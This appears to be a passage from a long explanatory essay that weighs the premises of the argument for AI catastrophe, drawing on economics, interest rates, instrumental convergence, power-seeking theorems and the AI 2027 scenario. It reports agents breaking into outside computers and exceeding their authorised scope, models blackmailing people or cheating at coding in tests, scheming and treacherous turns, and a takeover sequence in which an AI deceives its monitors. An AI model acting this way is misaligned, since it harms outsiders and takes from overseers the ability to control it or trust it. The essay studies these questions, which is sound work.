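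The two companies would have combined revenue of about $135 billion a year, equal to less than 0.5 per cent of American GDP, though many of their customers are outside the United States. If that revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion within two years and $3.5 trillion within three. Growth must either slow soon or become visible in national statistics before 2030. No such effect was visible by May 2026, when Thompson described American GDP growth as average and put unemployment at under 5 per cent.

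### Noah Smith on very capable AI and ordinary life

Noah Smith, who writes about economics in the newsletter Noahpinion, concedes more than most critics. He thinks machines smarter than people already exist, and cites an AI's disproof of the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Yet people still commute, sit at computers and collect a salary much as before. Productivity growth has been decent but not amazing, and slightly more people drive long-distance lorries than a decade ago.

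Some writers blame regulation and other frictions. Smith also considers that intelligence may have diminishing returns, so that humans are already close to the best possible performance at tasks such as choosing where to have lunch or recommending a film.

The observation is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The systems Smith has in mind are only months old, and electric motors also had little effect in their first few months. Nor are these systems superintelligent in the sense the catastrophe argument requires. OpenAI's agents, for example, still fail at most research tasks that take a person several hours. The lack of change in 2026 counts against the prediction that a machine able to prove difficult theorems would transform the world at once, but we can infer little from it about the effects of a machine that can do nearly every job.

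Smith himself gives reasons why large productivity gains could still come even if AI doesn't become much cleverer than people. A country can build more data centres and robots far more easily than it can raise its birth rate. AI may also find regularities in nature that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, as it seems to have done with language.

Smith's remaining reason concerns industrial skill, much of which exists only as habits spread across a workforce. Nobody at Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines, could write down how it makes such good glass. Chinese firms spent forty years learning the small tricks that make their rare-earth refining cheap. Smith suggests that a lagging company could record everything its workers and machines do, and AI could then keep proposing small improvements to test. Each test would still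 take time in a real plant. But if this worked, the slow final stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would be shorter, and past technologies would be a worse guide to AI.

### What interest rates should show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, to infer what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years, or dead, have less reason to save now. If enough people expect either, savings become scarce and borrowers have to offer a higher real rate. A low real rate would therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome, though a high one would not show which of the two they expect.

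The standard formula is called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*ψ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *ψ* measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. A higher risk of extinction raises *ρ*. With *ρ* at 1 per cent and *ψ* at 1, growth of 1 per cent a year gives a real rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. If growth stays at 1 per cent but there is a 10 per cent annual risk of extinction, the real rate is about 12 per cent.

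These examples assume that everyone is sure what will happen. Real investors have only probabilities, which changes the result a great deal. (The following calculation is not from the paper.) A bond that pays $100 in thirty years is worth nothing to its buyer if humanity has died out by then, and almost nothing if twenty years of explosive growth have made everyone nearly two hundred times as rich. If *p* is the chance that either happens by the time the bond matures, buyers will pay only about (1 − *p*) times the usual price. For a bond of *T* years, this adds −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to the yearly yield.

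| Chance of extinction or extreme abundance before the bond matures | Added to a ten-year yield | Added to a thirty-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25 per cent | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 per cent | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90 per cent | 23 points | 7.7 points |

The test is therefore a stronger check on forecasts for the next decade than on later ones. In the abundance case, the growth must also begin several years before the bond matures, or people will not yet be rich enough for the payment to have lost its value to them.

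### What yields do show

The American government sells inflation-protected bonds, whose yields measure real interest rates fairly directly. On 23 November 2026 the ten-year bond yielded 2.78 per cent and the thirty-year bond 3.19 per cent, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. With the values of *ρ* and *ψ* above, long-run American growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real rate of 3 per cent with no contribution from AI.

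Nobody knows exactly what yields would be without AI. If they would be only 1 per cent, the ten-year yield is compatible with investors seeing a chance of about 16 per cent that AI brings extinction or extreme abundance within ten years, and the thirty-year yield with a chance of about 48 per cent within 30 years. If investors thought *AI 2027* was more likely right than wrong, the ten-year yield should be close to 8 per cent or higher, and it is clearly lower. But the thirty-year yield is compatible with a good deal of worry about the 2040s.

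Defenders can point out that yields have risen sharply. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, notes that the thirty-year real yield rose from −0.6 per cent at the end of 2021 to 2.91 per cent in July 2026, the highest since the bond was reintroduced in 2010. A rise of nearly four points by November would be enormous if AI had caused it. But Richter attributes the low starting point to the US Federal Reserve, which had bought a large share of these bonds during the pandemic.

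The explanations for 2026 are similarly ordinary. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) blames heavy government borrowing and buyers who are more sensitive to price than central banks. An earlier *US-Anleihen* report, from mid-November, attributes that month's jump to expected increases in the Fed's rate. AI contributes in one way, since technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres and compete with the government for lenders' money. This pushes yields up whether or not lenders expect superintelligence.

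Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested AI's influence more carefully. The natural rate, which is the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Using four daily estimates of this rate, they added up its changes during three-day periods around important AI releases. If growing faith in AI had driven the rise, the rate should have gone up in those periods, but it fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall increase, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

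In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and also found that long-term yields fell around the releases. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. They conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of assets that have no direct connection with AI.

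Under the standard formula, however, the result would mean that a typical release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1. If thirty such effects were permanent and added up, investors would have cut their growth forecasts by 1.5 points during three years of rapid AI progress. That would be odd, so it is more likely that the simple formula leaves something out.

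### Reasons to doubt the test

Chow and his co-authors list several exceptions to their rule. Uncertainty about growth makes people save more as a precaution, which lowers the real rate. In the version of the formula that includes this effect, with *ψ* set to 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in growth lowers the rate by 2 points. Rates might also stay low if new products kept people eager to spend however rich they became, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. In either of these last two cases, an expectation of extinction would still raise rates.

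Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains from AI. Andrews and Farboodi describe models in which AI enriches people who already own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to lose. An abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model of unequal households in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by contrast, interest rates rise substantially before AI arrives, because households compete for the wealth that will determine how much machine labour each of them controls. Since plausible models differ even on whether rates would rise or fall, a yield of 3 per cent is weak evidence about expected growth.

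The link between growth and real rates has empirical support. Chow and colleagues found that higher real yields were associated with faster growth later in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. But that evidence comes from economies growing by a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed what bond markets do before growth of 30 per cent.

Investors might also be wrong. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low interest rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Defenders who choose the second conclusion have to explain why professionals with a great deal of money at stake have got this wrong.

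One answer is that investors may not profit from being right. An investor who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds. If the real yield on a thirty-year bond that pays nothing until maturity jumps from 3 to 6 per cent, its price falls by about 59 per cent. But the bet works only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. If they realise only at the end, the investor collects nothing if humanity goes extinct, and money that hardly matters if AI brings abundance. Meanwhile the investor has to pay for the bet every year, and clients may leave a fund that loses money for a decade. Ordinary savers face a milder version of the problem, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent still needs a pension if it doesn't happen.

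These obstacles explain how prices could stay wrong, but they are not evidence that prices are wrong. They are also weaker for explosive growth than for extinction, because explosive growth would take years, giving investors time to profit from the early signs.

Company investment points to much higher growth expectations than bonds do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double. They add that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter infer expectations of high GDP growth, with large uncertainty. The people who approve this spending may know more about AI than bond investors do, but they are also more exposed to hype, and a firm may invest because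 it fears falling behind a rival.

### AI that does not wait for customers

Even if the figures on adoption and interest rates all favoured the critics, defenders could still point out that an AI developer can use a new model for its own research the day training ends. Its staff are expert users, the work is already digital, and no regulator has to approve the change. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose to about a quarter within six months, which is much faster adoption than at any bank or hospital.

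Critics answer that improving a technology doesn't automatically lead people to adopt it. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which accuses commentators of confusing AI's self-improvement with ever faster adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a better AI design can't remove bottlenecks outside the AI system. In a footnote they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

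The answer holds for the wider economy, since an AI could improve tenfold inside a data centre without repairing any power lines. But it assumes that the important effects come after ordinary customers start using a system, while the feedback premise only requires a well-equipped developer to use its own. Whether that loop would sustain itself depends on research returns and compute, which the Census figures don't measure.

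An AI might also spread without anyone choosing to adopt it. Software can copy itself, and models have already broken out of test environments into other organisations' computers. A leading model is harder to copy than a computer virus because it runs on large amounts of specialised hardware that somebody owns and can switch off. An AI that spread this way would still depend on an economy that people run, at least until it had its own robots and power supplies.

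Slow diffusion therefore counts mainly against scenarios in which factories and robots multiply within a year or two. If catastrophe instead comes from AI systems gradually accumulating control, slow diffusion delays the danger and gives people time to respond, but doesn't remove the danger. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that a transformation can be slow and still unlike any before it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the economic argument doesn't settle the question of safety. They say their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can accept one set and reject the other. On safety, they argue that people can keep control of AI even without giving it the right goals.

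Slow adoption can even increase some risks. An attacker can use AI to find software flaws without anyone's approval, while a hospital or power company may take years to install AI defences because of the same caution, cost and regulation that slow its other uses of AI. Average adoption figures don't show this difference. A better measure of this risk would compare how quickly attackers start using a new capability with how quickly their targets protect themselves against it.

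## Would advanced AI have goals that threaten people?

The goals premise is that a machine that outperformed people at nearly everything probably wouldn't do only what they ask, although it could. The premise rests on two theses from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can be combined with high intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that things such as resources and continued existence help with almost any final goal.

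No prediction follows from orthogonality alone, because a highly intelligent machine could as easily have a harmless goal as a terrible one. The argument that AI would threaten people therefore depends mostly on instrumental convergence, which Bostrom uses to forecast how a machine would behave even when nobody knows its goals.

### Useful, likely, catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers often treat as one, and uses a comparison with money to show how much they differ in strength.

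| Claim | Applied to power | Applied to money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realisation | Power would help agents achieve many different goals | Most people could use more money |
| Goal pursuit | Many intelligent agents would seek power | Most people work for pay |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Many would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently | Most people would take over the world to get it |

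The catastrophe argument has to show that advanced AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree ("catastrophic goal pursuit"), but many of its defenders argue only that power would help it achieve its goals ("goal realisation"). Thorstad says the money from robbing a bank would help him, but he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him too, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take.

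Defenders reply that a superintelligence could gain power with few downsides, so it would have less reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, and under the orthogonality thesis we can't infer those from its intelligence. This answer is right about scruples, but it is less convincing about the risk of failure, which falls as skill rises, whatever the agent wants.

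Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If staying switched on raises an agent's chance of success from 90 to 90.01 per cent, it promotes the goal in one sense but gives the agent little reason to fight its operators.

The forecast also depends on what kind of agent the machine is. An agent that always chose whatever scored highest on a single measure would have a reason to control everything that affected the score. Grace points out that no physical system can do the calculations this requires, so real systems, including people, only approximate such an agent. She imagines an AI that makes Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, but its plans never include using nanotechnology on shoppers' brains, because nobody designed it to behave that way. Companies may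 well prefer such systems, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably. But they will pay more for agents that finish long tasks without help, which favours agents that keep looking for a way round each obstacle.

### Three arguments from evolution

Pinker argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Humans have both because their ancestors competed for food, mates and status, but engineers can build a problem-solver without that history.

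Pinker accepts orthogonality, since he separates intelligence from goals as sharply as Bostrom does. His argument works against stories in which an AI wants power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI may seek power or survival as a means to its other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", as quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

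Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that evolution could still give AI systems the drives they lack, because competition between companies would act on these systems as natural selection acts on animals and would favour selfish ones. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development is more like domestication. Breeders can choose to breed docile animals, and companies likewise keep the models that suit them. They accept that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision could become dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears. The comparison is also limited because breeders can select only for traits they can observe. A company that selects agents for finishing tasks may also be selecting for a readiness to ignore restrictions, if ignoring them helps and nobody notices.

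Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution differently, in an ice-cream analogy that is meant to show that training will produce goals nobody intended or could foresee. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and two of them wrote one of the papers on explosive growth discussed above, so they are hardly sceptical about AI's power. They argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every weight directly. They think gradient descent is closer to human learning, in which a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

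This seriously weakens the analogy as evidence that trained goals are almost impossible to predict, but it doesn't show that developers will get the goals they want. Gradient descent can adjust every weight, but only in response to what the network does in training, so it cannot distinguish between two networks that behave identically in training but differently elsewhere. Societies also fail to instil their values in everyone. Those that condemned lending at interest still had moneylenders.

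### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the catastrophe argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control requires general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. But orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. On this view, a machine intelligent enough to outwit everyone could also ask whether making paperclips was worthwhile.

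Defenders can answer that instrumental skill is enough for both steps. A fraudster may understand morality well and use that understanding to choose victims, and an AI could model human moral reasoning without being motivated by it. Still, the objection shows that their argument assumes a machine able to reconsider its goals would keep them.

Bostrom expects an agent to preserve its goals because an agent with new goals would stop working towards its present ones. Gallow finds some support for this. In a simple case, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose the better of two outcomes, while an agent that changes them gets a fixed third outcome. If its present desires are random, each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, so a calculation from his example makes keeping its desires the better choice two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*,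 Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this claim of Bostrom's, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace such intuitions with proofs. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward, and it always follows the plan with the highest total reward. A factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state *s* is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

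power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the best total reward available from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't affect it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a state with no exit, so its power is 1/2, the average value of such a number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, the power is 9/10.

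The theorems generalise this. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. If the two choices also lead to separate regions, moving towards the larger set of options is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" is defined here by shuffling any set of rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many shuffles favour each choice.

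In a simple example, an operator asks an agent to stop. The agent can shut down, or it can stay on and finish its task, start another, or seize the operator's computers. Four different values can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. Shutting down ranks first in six, so the other 18, or 75 per cent, favour staying on. But only six favour seizing the computers, the same number as favour shutting down.

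A defender will say that seizing the computers opens up more options. If it let the AI choose between ten of 13 possible outcomes, about 77 per cent of shuffled goals would favour it. The result therefore depends on how many outcomes each choice leads to. Gallow doubts that disempowering humanity would give an AI more options, because other agents tend to force more decisions on it than an empty world would.

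Now suppose developers train the agent to stop when asked, and the training succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the agent gets a random shuffle of the values.

| Possible outcomes of staying on | Share of all shuffled goals that favour staying on | Share of trained agents that stay on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 per cent | 3.75 per cent |
| 99 | 99 per cent | 4.95 per cent |
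| 999 | 99.9 per cent | 4.995 per cent |

As the number of outcomes grows, the middle column approaches 100 per cent, but the last column can never exceed 5 per cent because it depends on how reliable the training is, which the theorems don't cover. Turner and colleagues say that their results concern optimal policies, and they leave extending them to trained policies for later work. The 95 per cent figure is invented. A defender could also fairly say that a 5 per cent failure rate would be intolerable in a superintelligence, especially since every copy of a flawed model shares the flaw.

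### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad first objects that the theorems don't explain why an AI would try to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown only helps explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying. Turner's team conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but offered little argument for this.

His second objection replaces the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. With 1,000 such states in the tree above, 99.7 per cent of shuffled goals would favour Dreamland. If that is a good prediction, the danger has an easy solution. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland as much like being switched off, then counting states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

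Thorstad also argues that shuffled versions of an agent's goals are weak evidence about its actual goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't hold his actual values by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to shuffle the numbers that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous.

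Gallow grants Bostrom more, assuming for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Even then, he finds only three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. In one illustration, the agent picks among three options with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent, a bias too small to predict its choice reliably. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

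A bias towards having more choices later is also not the same as a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if the agent survives. More of the possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

Some defenders of instrumental convergence have responded with weaker claims. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an "important kernel of truth" in the thesis, but accepts that in many situations no option clearly brings more power than another, so the thesis doesn't help to predict what an agent will choose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage for an agent whatever its goal, so its argument doesn't rely on random desires. It concedes that knowing the direction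 of an incentive but not its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

### From possible goals to trained ones

Training is known to go wrong in two ways. In reward mis-specification, developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In goal misgeneralisation, a goal that works in training fails elsewhere. When keys were plentiful, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

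Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced AI from these failures, because they involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a difficult task.

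An AI's goals may not need to be perfect. Grace notes that people's values differ, so a future controlled by an AI whose values were no further from yours than a stranger's might be no worse than one controlled by strangers. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because a future designed without regard for boredom might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks terrible, yet image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. People may leave out a whole component when they write a list from memory, but systems that learn from examples tend to make smaller errors.

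She allows for one important exception, a system preparing a treacherous turn, whose real goal could be almost anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a reason to expect something similar. Seeking power often helps an agent achieve results that earn rewards, so developers who punish the cases they see may teach it to seek power discreetly. The paper cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. This argument is more useful than the theorems because it is about training and predicts that agents trained mainly to finish tasks will overstep more often, particularly where nobody is watching.

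### Arguments that count goals

A schemer is a system that hides its goals in order to gain power later. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith considers an argument that training will tend to produce schemers because there are more possible schemers than honest systems. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific goal.

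Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They describe a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. The number of possible functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions give wrong answers to other sums. A counting argument therefore predicts that the network will memorise its examples and fail on other sums, but such networks learn to add.

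Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced neural networks that classified their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training reached a nearby network that was right 98.5 per cent of the time, so training evidently doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data. Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that it does on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, someone who counts only "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a probability of one half.

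They also deny that training must give an AI a real inner goal, whether right or wrong. In their view, to say an AI has a goal is to summarise its behaviour. They imagine a hospital program that generates many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough plans, they argue, it would find nonsense that happened to score well, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, rather than devise a plot to blackmail the hospital.

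The parody works against an argument that relies on counting alone, and Carlsmith himself never thought the counting argument especially principled. But the parody has a gap, because scheming is harder to detect than memorisation. Researchers know from tests on new examples that networks generalise, but a schemer would pass those tests too, since behaving well under test is part of scheming. Engineers also learned to prevent memorisation by seeing it happen and trying remedies, which is harder when the fault is hidden. In the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety*, the argument holds only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Success at addition is some reason to expect training to favour natural solutions, but it isn't yet a strong reason to expect the same in a situation no training run contains, where the system could disobey safely.

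Some defenders of the counting argument say we should count settings of a network's weights instead of possible functions, because training searches through weights. That would be better, but nobody knows how to do it. Belrose and Pope have therefore removed one reason to expect schemers, but they give little assurance that there will be none.

### Can evidence count against the premise?

Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way. Barnett and his co-authors reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

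The comparison is partly unfair, since nobody trained the colleague by rewarding displays of generosity, and we have long experience of colleagues but not of advanced AI. Defenders also have a good reply to the general charge. If the possibility of a treacherous turn makes an AI's good behaviour uninformative, that behaviour can't confirm the critics' forecast either.

That reply means the defenders' confidence has to come from the evolution analogy and the counting arguments, which are too weak to support near-certainty.

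Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence includes models that blackmailed people or chose to kill someone in invented scenarios, one that regularly cheated at coding, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human. That is fair but not very reassuring, because a superintelligence with the ambitions of a human tyrant would also be dangerous.

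Anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence for a theory must also count its absence as evidence against it. Suppose that a certain kind of misbehaviour is 60 per cent likely if AI systems have alien drives and 30 per cent likely if they don't. Seeing it would then double the odds of alien drives, and not seeing it would cut them by about 43 per cent. Defenders of the theory can choose different percentages, but any that make misbehaviour raise the odds will also make its absence lower them.

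The two sides also disagree about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers get one try, because a superintelligence with bad goals would not allow a second. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They add that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by finding and fixing problems. The time developers would have during those stages depends on the feedback premise. If AI research accelerates sharply, they may have few chances to correct a model before the next one replaces it.

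### Agents that exceeded their authority

The events of 2026 provide better evidence than invented scenarios. In the break-ins already mentioned, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what their developers had authorised. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

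These incidents show that capable agents sometimes pursue an assigned task in ways their developers would have forbidden. That counts against Thorstad's reliance on moral understanding, because such models can presumably explain why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong, yet they did it anyway. The incidents also fit the prediction that training agents to finish tasks will encourage them to overstep. For Barnett and his co-authors, the record is mixed. OpenAI caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but the break-ins had already affected outsiders.

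The incidents do not show that any system has a lasting aim to remove humans, or even to gain power beyond what a task seemed to need. METR investigated one of the attacks and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Their behaviour was closer to that of the agent with the bucket on its head than to Bostrom's treacherous turn, although it did far more damage. An agent of this kind could still cause a disaster if its task were large enough and people were in the way.

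Evidence that an AI agent had a lasting aim would have to show the same unassigned aim appearing across unrelated tasks, persisting after each task ended, and leading the agent to give up some of its reward. Investigators could look for this in agents' records and, as methods for examining models improve, in the models' internal workings.

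## Could AI overpower people, and would it gain by doing so?

The power premise is that an AI could win a conflict with people and would have good reason to start one. Either part could be false even if the other is true.

### From capability to power

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue for measuring power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes this passage in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in order to dispute it. People today are born hardly more intelligent than people of the Stone Age, but technology has given them far more power. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people.

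Their essay includes a diagram of two views of how AI might escape control, which dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, considers the heart of the disagreement. On one view, a more capable model is more or less automatically a more powerful one. On the other, laws, incentives and institutions affect how much power a capable model gains, and can keep people safe. For example, a model that writes excellent battle plans would still need someone to give it an army. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor made the same point about *AI 2027* in a 2025 podcast, saying that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world.

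Grace supports this by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people have discovered, built and organised. An AI slightly smarter than a person is therefore unlikely to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

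This is a good objection to the idea that a single, isolated AI genius could overpower people, but a weaker one when there are many AIs. *AI 2027* describes 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed, which is as much thinking as 15 million people could do. Grace accepts that enough AI labour could take over the world and that AI systems would probably coordinate better than people. She says the usual argument leaves out the empirical questions of how much AI labour there would be and how much of it would go towards seizing power.

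She also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The salary figures are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range. Her point about social position is stronger. An AI that can't own property, vote or keep its wages has to gain power through people who can, and they may not trust it. She also notes that the catastrophe argument would apply almost word for word to corporations, which pursue their own goals and can do things no individual can, yet haven't destroyed us. Corporations consist of people, which probably explains much of the difference, but proponents of the argument should then make that distinction explicit.

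The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will decide how quickly AI gains influence. It cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the American Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies, over a year earlier than the scenario had predicted. These figures show that governments want AI, but a civil servant who uses a chatbot to draft letters does not give it any authority.

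*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the dispute as a gap, *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, restrain and stop them. It cautions that a growing gap does not establish catastrophe. If capability rises from 20 to 60 while control rises from 100 to 120, *G* grows from −80 to −60, but control still exceeds capability. Nobody has a scale that measures both, so a claim that AI is outrunning control usually concerns only the direction of change.

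People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. A bank may be unable to follow each decision its trading software makes but still be able to switch the software off. The catastrophe argument requires an irreversible loss of control at the highest level.

### What the race ending needs

The race ending of *AI 2027* is specific enough to show what such a loss would take.

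| Kind of step | What has to happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers | Two members change their votes |
| Technical | Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4, while weaker AIs watch | The monitors or an outside inspector find proof |
| Institutional | Officials come to depend on Agent-5, and American and Chinese commanders take people out of military decisions | Either country keeps human approval and a separate way to shut the AI down |
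| Industrial | Factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and output keeps doubling | Chips, parts or skilled workers run short |
| Institutional | The American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with one system, Consensus-1, that serves their goals and not people's | The AIs can't agree, or inspectors discover the deception |
| Industrial | Machines run mines, power stations and chip plants without people | One essential job still needs a person |
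| Physical | Biological weapons infect nearly everyone unnoticed, and drones kill the survivors | Detection or protection leaves many people alive |

Pinker's heading for this ending is "Really? Really?" The story does sound absurd, but disbelief doesn't show which step fails. Someone who doubts the drones but accepts the rest still expects people to lose control of the world.

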